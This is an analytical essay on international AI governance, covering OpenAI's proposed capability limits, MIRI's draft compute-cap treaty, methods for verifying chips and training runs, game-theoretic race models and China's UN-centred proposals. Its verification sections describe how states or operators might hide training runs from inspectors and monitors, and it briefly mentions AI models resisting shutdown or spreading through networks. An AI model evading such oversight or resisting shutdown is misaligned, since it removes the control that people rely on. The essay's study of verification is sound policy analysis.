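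*People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposes that competing AI developers agree on limits. These could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is far beyond our understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The post does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or the penalty for breaking the rules, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

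OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each next word in a piece of text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. A rival government would probably trust a score only if it could run the test itself, on text that the developer had not used in training. A model can also become more capable, for example by learning to operate software, without getting better at predicting text.

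Companies could adopt such limits faster than governments could ratify a treaty, but their promises would bind neither Washington nor Beijing. OpenAI's leaders have also appealed to governments. Constantin reports that Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that Altman and Pachocki called for an international body that could slow frontier development. OpenAI has a commercial interest in binding rules. It says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost," and a rule that also bound its rivals would reduce that cost.

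### What the draft treaty would require

MIRI's draft is the only one of the three with enough detail to examine as an agreement between states. It had a forerunner in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus, and a technical body would run the inspections. The rules for training a new model depend on the number of operations:

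- Above 10²⁴, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must show inspectors its code and data, and an American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- Below 10²², developers need no permission.

The upper limit is low enough to stop developers from training another model like China's DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. They could keep running their existing models, but could add only a limited amount of further training. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips (about $500,000 for all 16 in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility. The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train.

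Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, so they propose a staged version that begins with confidence-building and transparency measures, much as supporters of small agreements would. But they regard those measures as steps toward a halt, which is the kind of drift R Street warned about.

### Counting and locating chips

Checking starts with chips because developers need thousands of them to train a frontier model, and few companies can make the essential parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that it is technically feasible today for inspectors to follow every new chip from the factory to a declared data center.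 But China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

Chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI, a research organization, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Identifying a chip's owner also doesn't establish where the chip is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15 percent of all the chips, though it looked only for large buildings.

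Satellites can help, mainly by spotting cooling equipment. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on visibility with training times. These times are based on Scher and colleagues' estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, and they assume that larger groups of chips work just as efficiently.

| Hidden facility, in H100-equivalents | Power draw | What a satellite could see | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
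|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | About 1 day | About 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | About 12 days | About 3 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; it fits in a 12-meter container | About 4 months | About 32 years |

MIRI's limit is therefore much harder to police than a higher one would be. Someone with a hundred chips in a container could break the draft treaty within four months. Passing 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, in the same time would require a building that satellites can usually find.

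A state that deliberately hid the building would have a better chance of avoiding detection. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Electricity use would not necessarily reveal one either. According to Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, less than the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce.

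Disclosing an honest count would also be risky. Under the draft treaty, each country would register the location, type and number of its chips within 120 days and update the list every 90 days. A rival would learn from the register how much computing power the country had and, in a war, which buildings to bomb.

### Inspecting data centers

Inspectors at a declared data center could compare the chips with the register, look for unregistered ones and confirm that chips meant to be off were off. They would also learn the building's layout and equipment, and a dishonest inspector might try to steal a model. For this reason, the draft treaty lets militaries and intelligence agencies replace some visits with automated checks.

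Governments know how to run inspections of this kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. For AI, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote video inspection of data centers as relatively established, and suggests using export controls to test methods that a later treaty could adopt. China might not welcome this, because it is the main target of those controls.

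The draft provides for challenge inspections of undeclared sites, up to 20 a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its only initial members are China and the United States, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

### Checking what a chip is computing

A data center full of declared chips might be answering customers' questions, which the draft treaty allows, or training a forbidden model. The two activities look different from outside the chip because, with the methods of 2025, chips had to exchange far more data during training than while running a finished model. Inspectors could therefore prevent large training runs by requiring slow cables between the chips.

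Where training is legal up to a limit, inspectors need to know more. One method that Baker and colleagues describe works roughly like an audit:

1. The operator declares every job that the chips ran, and keeps the code and data.
2. Inspectors pick some of the jobs and rerun parts of them on a small group of computers that both countries trust, to see whether they get the same results.
3. Sensors in the data center measure power use, from which inspectors estimate how much computing the chips did in total.
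4. The declared jobs have to add up to that total. A gap suggests a hidden job.

Devices on the cables could provide a separate check by intercepting the data that chips exchange. Security features inside the chips could also log the chips' work, and might eventually give the most exact record. Each approach has a problem of trust. China would have to rely on features in American-designed chips, for instance, and either country might suspect the other of tampering with a sensor. All three would also handle code, data or models that companies guard closely. Technology for keeping these confidential would let a rival learn little beyond whether the operator had complied, but if it failed, the rival could obtain the model itself.

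This is the least mature part of verification. Baker and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that operators could probably get around the technical methods until researchers had made substantial progress. Researchers began testing some of these methods in 2026. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already produce to distinguish training from other work, including when the operator tries to deceive the system. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the current flowing to an Nvidia H200 chip while bouts of training were hidden in work declared as ordinary service to users. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a group of chips and the outside world, to avoid relying on a processor that only one side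 trusts. A treaty would need such methods to work across many thousands of chips, even against a government that had years to prepare.

They would also not show whether a model was dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. AI has no equivalent measurement that reveals harm in advance. Inspectors can count computing operations, but the count is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

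### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Spies, satellites and intercepted messages matter most for undeclared sites. Both countries already use these methods and do not need the other's consent. Using them reveals nothing to the other side until a government wants to prove an accusation, when it may have to expose an agent or an intercept. Outsiders may therefore find the accusation hard to verify. The draft treaty borrows a rule from Cold War arms control that bars each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar means of observation.

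Whistleblowers could report any kind of violation, including secret research that uses few chips. The draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations, ban retaliation, and oblige member states to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Baker and colleagues consider such programs ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. The offer of asylum would probably help least with a small military project, whose staff the government can choose for loyalty and keep from traveling. A large project would need hundreds of engineers and builders, any of whom might report it. Because whistleblowers might also disclose trade secrets unrelated to the treaty, Baker and colleagues recommend narrowly defined, nonpublic channels.

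### When cheating stops paying

Inspectors do not have to catch every cheat. A government that weighs costs against benefits will keep an agreement if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country would gain 10 by cheating and lose 40 if caught. If it keeps the gain even when caught, the chance of detection must exceed 10 ÷ 40, or 25 percent, for cheating to bring an expected net loss. The expected loss from being caught is 8 at a 20 percent chance of detection and 12 at 30 percent, compared with the gain of 10. If discovery also ended the project and wiped out the gain, a chance above 20 percent would be enough.

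Several weak methods can reach the threshold together. If three independent methods each have a 10 percent chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one exposes it is 27 percent. In practice the methods would not be fully independent, because a state careful enough to hide a building from satellites would probably also vet the people who work in it.

The penalty for being caught depends on how other governments respond. If they responded only half the time, the expected penalty in the example would fall from 40 to 20, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 50 percent to deter cheating. A government that believed superintelligence would give it lasting dominance might put the gain above 40, in which case even certain detection would not deter it. MIRI argues that there would be no such gain, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would also destroy the country that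 built it. Leaders who accepted that would have little reason to cheat, but Trump has dismissed such fears.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds time to the calculation. Monitoring must expose a secret project before it succeeds, so the chance of detection is 1 − e^(−mw), where m is the average number of findings per month and w is the number of months the project takes. In the paper's example, a 32 percent chance is enough to deter cheating, and an average of one finding every 31 months achieves it, which implies a project of about a year. If faster chips cut the project to six months, monitoring would have to produce findings twice as often to keep the same deterrent effect.

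Deterring cheating also takes less monitoring than making countries safe from it. With a 32 percent chance of being caught, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To bring that down to 10 percent, monitoring would have to produce findings about six times as often. Such monitoring is expensive and requires countries to give up some secrecy. In the model, deterring cheating can take more monitoring than countries will accept as a condition of joining.

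### Punishment, power and a moving limit

Critics can ask who would punish the United States or China for breaking a binding agreement. The draft treaty starts with sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, permits "Protective Actions" that include cyber sabotage and military attacks on data centers. Because the Executive Council works by consensus, either country could veto a finding against itself, and the other would have to act alone. An attack on a Chinese or American data center could start a war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues answer that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent, and that the treaty would limit attacks, for example by requiring them to stop once the danger had passed. They concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

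A more believable penalty is that the other country would stop complying too. The violator would then lose the benefit of its rival's restraint, and nobody would need to vote or attack. This works only if the other country learns of the violation before the violator gains a decisive lead.

The checks could give some people too much power. The draft allows officials to switch off chips remotely and to monitor where AI researchers work. Officials could use the remote switch to pressure any business that relied on those chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action, and that checks should cover only projects that use thousands of chips for months. MIRI's 16-chip limit would cover much smaller projects. MIRI argues that without a treaty, a single company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. That argument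 will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but others may see permanent surveillance against a distant danger. Two countries would also be making rules for everyone else's chips, which may discourage other states from joining.

The technical limit would also have to keep falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 40 in five years, far too few for a satellite to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as the limit falls. The technical body could lower the limit immediately for 30 days, after which either the United States or China could veto the change.

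MIRI's main answer is the ban on research. It estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and notice if a group disappeared into a secret project. But it accepts that a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might go undetected. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that published work on verification may help such a group.

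The draft restricts the training of new models and mostly leaves existing ones alone, because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to advance AI research much. That assumption is already outdated, since OpenAI has pointed to early evidence that AI is speeding up the research. Scher and colleagues had written that once models could substantially automate AI development, a treaty would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. Inspectors would then have to distinguish a model designing its successor from one helping a customer write software, which MIRI considers much harder than detecting a training run.

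## The case against relying on talks with Beijing

Supporters of a US-China agreement assume that the United States gains by accepting a rule if China accepts it too, and that China would keep its word. Some skeptics reject the first assumption because they think Americans are safest when their country leads in AI. They would refuse a rule that slowed American developers even if inspectors could prove that China was obeying it. Other skeptics would accept such a rule but doubt that China would obey it. Better verification might persuade the second group, but not the first.

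### The argument for leading

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose the "lead first" view but set it out carefully. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every kind of intellectual work. Its supporters make four assumptions:

- Developers can build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls it first will be able to dominate everyone else, including by military force.
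- A country's security and prosperity depend on who that is.
- A rival is already racing to build it, or soon will be.

If all four hold, a country that slows down may have to permanently accept terms set by its rival. The most common fear is that an authoritarian state would use AGI to abolish free elections and keep itself in power indefinitely. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the US set up a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first.

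Supporters also argue that a fast pace can make AI safer. Safety researchers need advanced models to study, and may be able to use them as assistants. A country with a long lead could stop to fix a dangerous fault and still finish first. Delay would also postpone medical and economic benefits.

A rule worded identically for both countries might still slow American companies more than Chinese ones. An American company that broke it could be sued, exposed by journalists, or reported to Congress by its own employees. A Chinese company would mainly have to worry about its own government, which might have approved the violation.

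The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The institute argued that a halt by the US alone would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). This is a good argument against a one-sided halt, but it doesn't apply to the treaty MIRI drafted, which would stop both countries.

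### What Trump and his officials have said

The "lead first" view is close to official US policy. On 24 September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the US totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI," according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A month later, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) called such efforts "counterproductive." AFP's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Kratsios repeated the rejection at the New Delhi AI summit in February.

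These statements do not rule out every agreement with China. According to the UN transcript of the 2025 meeting, Kratsios also said that a flourishing future depended partly on the "cooperation of statesmen" and the sovereignty of nations. Washington also does not object to global standards if they are American. Kratsios told the Council that the US wanted to make its AI the global gold standard, and CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that a July executive order on AI exports aims to spread American technology, standards and governance models worldwide.

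Trump went further after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September 2026 asking AI companies to slow down. Trump replied on social media that the threat to human existence was a "hoax" and that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Ten days after the essay, he told the UN General Assembly that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said that whoever masters the technology first wins (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*), and promised to make sure that it was the US (Revell, 2026, *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*).

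Trump argued against the warnings by saying that the same people had wrongly predicted disaster from climate change. He was criticizing the people, which does not rebut their evidence. Borenstein (2026) notes in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had opened the session with a new UN science report warning of a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm.

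On 24 September, hours before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." He also wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" Xi told reporters later that day that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted this as some openness to setting boundaries. Trump was still partly right about China's position. Shortly before, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, and neither Washington nor Beijing supported the call.

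At the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management. News agencies reported his next words differently. Bloomberg's report, published by Business Standard as *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), says he opposed "any form of robust regulation." The Turkish state news agency reported the phrase as "globalist regulation" (Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026)). If he said "globalist," his opposition would still allow strict American rules or a deal between two governments.

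EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also spoke in favor of minimum guardrails the same day, and that China's Foreign Ministry recorded him as calling for cooperation on super intelligence. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, had already noticed in September that Trump's public posture and his government's private diplomacy were not fully consistent. They are easier to reconcile if "lead first" is about speed. An incident channel doesn't slow anyone down, so Trump can accept one and still intend to win. A shared standard that could delay the release of an American model would be much harder for him to accept.

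### Two versions of the race

Game theory helps distinguish the two kinds of skeptic. Suppose each country must choose whether to race to build AGI or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to the US. China's payoffs are the mirror image.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| US races, China holds back | 4 | 3 |
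| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| US holds back, China races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, with values from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the US does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if China holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 by holding back. A promise to hold back is worth little on its own, because each side gains by breaking it.

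The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. The only change from the prisoner's dilemma is that the top two values have traded places. If China holds back, the US now prefers to hold back as well, but it still needs to race if China does. Its choice depends on p, the chance that China will hold back:

- Holding back is worth 4p.
- Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p).

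With these invented numbers, holding back is the better choice if p is above two-thirds. Skeptics who distrust Beijing can accept that the race is a stag hunt and still think p is much lower. Inspections would help by giving each side more reason to trust the other.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty would have to penalize racing as well as build confidence, because a country that was certain of its rival's restraint would have even more to gain by racing. If the penalty for racing alone were more than 1 point, racing alone would be worth less than shared restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt.

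Trump's remarks imply preferences less favorable to a deal than those in either game. A president who expects the US to win may prefer a race with China to shared restraint. If so, he would not want an agreement to hold back, however well inspectors enforced it.

### Is being first worth the danger?

The "lead first" skeptics and the supporters of an agreement disagree mainly about whether the advantage of being first outweighs the added danger of hurrying. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, reaches the same conclusion with a formal model. In the model, countries tend to speed up when they think the advantage of being first exceeds the risks. When they think the risks are greater, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

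In the model, leaders act on the risk they perceive. A president who considers the danger a hoax will see a prize with almost no downside. MIRI's researchers see almost no prize, because they expect an uncontrolled superintelligence to destroy its builder too. Fear also reduces the trust that a deal requires. In the stag hunt, if the value of a race between the two countries falls from 2 to 1, the US needs to be only 50 percent sure that China will cooperate.

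Roussel and colleagues assume that a country that races runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and that a pause removes it. They find that a mutual pause can serve both countries' interests if losing control would be harmful enough relative to the benefits of winning. Two of their other results support the skeptics. A race is likely when the countries are close to parity, because the fear of coming second is strongest then, and the gap between the best American and Chinese models is now small. Under other conditions, the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe while the country behind takes the opportunity to race, which is the outcome that worries Americans who distrust China.

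*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a harsher model, in which rivals race however large the catastrophe would be. There is some logic to this, because if a disaster would hit both countries whoever caused it, a country that holds back alone gives up the prize without protecting anyone. But each model's result depends on what its designers assumed about the prize and the danger. Nobody has measured either, so the models can help show where the disagreement lies but cannot settle it.

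Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the assumption that the winner of an AI race could dominate everyone else. A rival that fell behind could steal the leading model, since no major AI company can yet keep out a determined state. It could also sabotage or even bomb the leader's data center. Very rapid improvements might put one country far ahead, but they would also make that country more likely to lose control of its own AI.

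They therefore lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as shared restraint. But a stag hunt requires shared restraint to be worth more than racing alone. With a tie, a country with the slightest doubt about its rival would still do better to race, because racing is just as good if the rival holds back and better if it doesn't. The authors argue that cooperation would bring further benefits, and that racing would add many dangers even for the winner.

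### How a lead affects safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, examine how much care the competitors would take. In their model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
2. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down.
3. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.6 has a 40 percent chance of causing one.

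The teams' enmity toward each other ranges from 0, where they do not care who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table uses the paper's formulas for two teams, in a case where giving up all precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in capability.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
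| Nobody's capability, including their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

The scale is artificial, so these percentages are not forecasts. But in the model, less enmity always means less danger, which favors talks if they build trust. Adding competitors usually increases the danger. With five teams that know everyone's capability, the chance of disaster at enmity 1 rises from 67 to 83 percent. A deal between two governments would therefore do less good if several companies in each country kept competing.

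The "lead first" skeptics' best technical argument also comes from the model. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.1 and a lead of 0.5 gives 0.5, so a country far ahead can be more careful. But halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead, and it doesn't require the other country to fall behind. A US policy that increased both the lead and the enmity could leave the danger unchanged.

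The paper's most surprising result is that the teams are safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is, so information can be harmful. Skeptics could use this against any exchange that tells China how close an American company is to a breakthrough. It is a weaker argument against talks about accidents or testing methods, which need not reveal much about capability. Companies also publish their benchmark scores, so complete ignorance is no longer possible. At an enmity of 0.5, two teams that know each other's capability are safer than two that know only their own.

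### China's record

People who doubt that China would keep an agreement point to its past behavior. They note that after the official session in Geneva in May 2024, the two governments did not hold another for more than two years. But Asia Society mostly blames Washington's staffing for the gap. Beijing may share responsibility for the five months between August 2024, when it announced plans for a second round, and Biden's departure.

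A related complaint is that the US sent technology specialists to Geneva while China sent diplomats. This is only partly true, because China's science and industry ministries also took part. It is also out of date. A Chinese vice premier and the US Treasury secretary led the September 2026 session, and neither is an AI specialist, so any lack of expertise now affects both sides.

In *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, published in September, Stan (2026) called the May 2026 Beijing summit another failure. The presidents had discussed shared safety standards but signed nothing, and Beijing later dismissed the American AI industry's proposal to slow down as fearmongering. But the presidents did agree in May to hold a dialogue, and the first session took place within days of Stan's article.

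China's refusal of a call in February 2023 is more serious. On 4 February, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon said it immediately requested a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and the Chinese defense minister, Wei Fenghe, and that Beijing declined. China's defense ministry confirmed the refusal a few days later, saying the American action had not created the right atmosphere for talks.

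The Chinese side received the request and turned it down. That makes the episode a more worrying precedent, because even a technically perfect incident channel would fail if Beijing refused calls in protest. The two countries' defense chiefs did not hold substantive talks again until April 2024.

Some facts make the refusal look less damning. The day before, Washington had postponed Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing, so both governments were using contact as a bargaining tool. Blinken met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Munich two weeks later. The balloon was already in the sea when the Pentagon called, so nobody needed a quick answer to prevent a collision. But if an AI agent were spreading through a power company's network, a delay of even a few hours could do real damage.

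Beijing lets talks lapse and refuses calls when relations are bad, as when it suspended arms-control talks in 2024, but these episodes don't show it breaking a written limit. The dangerous encounters that continued after the maritime agreements of 1998 and 2014 are more direct evidence about compliance. Skeptics therefore have good reason to doubt a channel that depends on Chinese goodwill during a crisis. They have less evidence about how China would treat a precise rule checked by inspectors, because the two countries have never had such a rule for AI.

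### What the replies can answer

Jeannette Chu, the former export control attaché in Beijing, defends talks because they show Washington where China is heading. Her argument holds even if China cannot be trusted, so careful skeptics should want this information too. In a small example from Geneva, the makeup of the Chinese delegation gave outside analysts a clue to what Beijing wanted from the talks.

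Chu's argument does not solve the problem of Beijing refusing calls during an emergency. What American officials learn in quiet months would be of limited use then, although they might know whom else to try. Chinese officials can also choose what to show, and they learn about the US in return. For people who think the US should lead, the argument shows at most that the US gives up little by talking, and it gives them no reason to accept a rule.

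Other critics worry that the "lead first" view will create the race it describes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea takes hold. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had also argued in 2025 that no real race had begun, noting that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI and that companies were still publishing many frontier models. Wu's roadmap is evidence to the contrary, though it describes a company's ambition rather than a national program.

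The critics have a stronger case on American influence over China's choice. In a stag hunt, China also has to estimate how likely the United States is to hold back. Trump has told the UN that the US will win and told APEC that he will not allow rules to stifle AI. Chinese leaders who wanted an agreement would have as much reason to doubt Washington as American skeptics have to doubt Beijing.

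## Beijing's case for rules made through the United Nations

The Chinese government is willing to talk to Washington about AI, but it wants all states to set the world's AI rules, mainly through the United Nations. Xi announced the basis of this policy, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in October 2023. The government added a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, and Xi restated the policy in a keynote speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. A US-China deal on incident alerts would easily fit this policy. A treaty like MIRI's, in which the two countries set a limit for everyone, would be much harder for Beijing to defend to other governments.

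### What China asks for

Chinese officials have described the UN's role in different ways. In the 2023 initiative, China supported talks within the UN framework on creating an international institution to govern AI. In its 2025 action plan, China called the UN the "main channel" and backed the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue that UN members have since set up. In the Shanghai speech, which Xinhua published in full, Xi referred only to the UN's "important role," though in September the Foreign Ministry again called for a central role. The changes in wording may be unintentional, but China had founded an AI organization outside the UN the day before Xi spoke.

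Beijing also wants every state to have a say in AI rules. In November 2026, a commentary in Economic Daily, a state newspaper, complained that developing countries still had far too little representation and that governance was fragmented. Whatever Beijing's motives for raising it, the complaint has a factual basis. Most countries had no part in the early rule-making. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's advisory body on AI found that 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent initiatives outside the UN.

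The 2023 initiative asserts that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. The words "social system" give a one-party state the same claim as a democracy. In Shanghai, Xi warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI." On this view, a safety rule can do harm if it keeps useful technology from countries short of doctors or teachers.

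China also objects to rules made by closed groups. In the 2023 initiative, it opposed exclusive groups and unilateral measures that obstruct other countries' AI development. Xi announced the initiative a day after Washington tightened its export controls on AI chips. In Shanghai, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI," a phrase that covers the export controls without naming them.

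Beijing's position leaves room for common safety standards. Xi called for closer coordination of "governance rules and technical standards" and for a global framework, based on consensus, "at an early date." Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens by describing AI as an international public good. It also proposes grading AI risks, testing for them, sharing information about threats and preparing for emergencies. The incident channel therefore involves little that Beijing had not already proposed. The difficulty is the call for consensus, because the UN has 193 members and a rule they all accept will probably require little of any of them. Consensus would also let China block any rule it disliked.

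### Xi on human control

Xi told the Shanghai conference that countries should keep AI "always under human control" and keep refining their measures "to forestall loss of control." Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research organization, wrote in a comment for DigiChina's *Forum*, published by Stanford University, that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He had raised it at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general. Xi also separated "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, and Arcesati thinks "inherent" might refer to safety flaws in a model's design.

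But "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy. Arcesati lists political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Communist Party's top theory journal, published the day before the speech, seemed to favor a broad meaning that includes preserving human judgment and power. An American researcher who endorses human control might be thinking of a model that resists being switched off, while a Chinese official who endorses it might be thinking of a chatbot that criticizes the party.

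*'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of Xi's September talks with Trump in Washington, in which Xi said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other." According to the ministry, Trump agreed that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning, and Trump had called fears about AI a hoax earlier that month.

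Roytburg noticed that Xi's public remarks at the White House closely matched what Yoshua Bengio and Pakistan's foreign minister had told the UN Security Council a day earlier. The match probably helped China look responsible, but Xi did not need to borrow the phrase because it was already in the July speech and the 2023 initiative.

At the APEC meetings in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi presented AI to the region's leaders as a source of growth. He called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and proposed an "open ecosystem for innovation," according to the text Xinhua published. A day earlier he had told business executives that the region's economies were too different for "a uniform approach" (Xinhua). That remark was about economic cooperation in general, but it is consistent with what China wants for AI. Xi chose a different emphasis for Trump, whom he also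 met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account of that meeting, he repeated September's call to keep AI under human control, which doesn't conflict with his message about growth.

### How WAICO came about

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Geopolitechs reported that China tentatively planned to put the headquarters in the same city. Li warned of an emerging AI "monopoly," according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, and invited developing countries to help write fairer rules. Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025* reports that Chinese officials responded to concerns about competition with the UN by calling the new body a "useful supplement."

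That November, Xi promoted the idea at the APEC summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, which Trump left before the leaders' meeting. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Xi said the organization could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community."

Still, no country formally announced that it would join until the following July, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the Chinese government stepped up its preparations in June 2026 and mentioned them at the launch of a white paper on global governance. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described the organization as an answer to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide.

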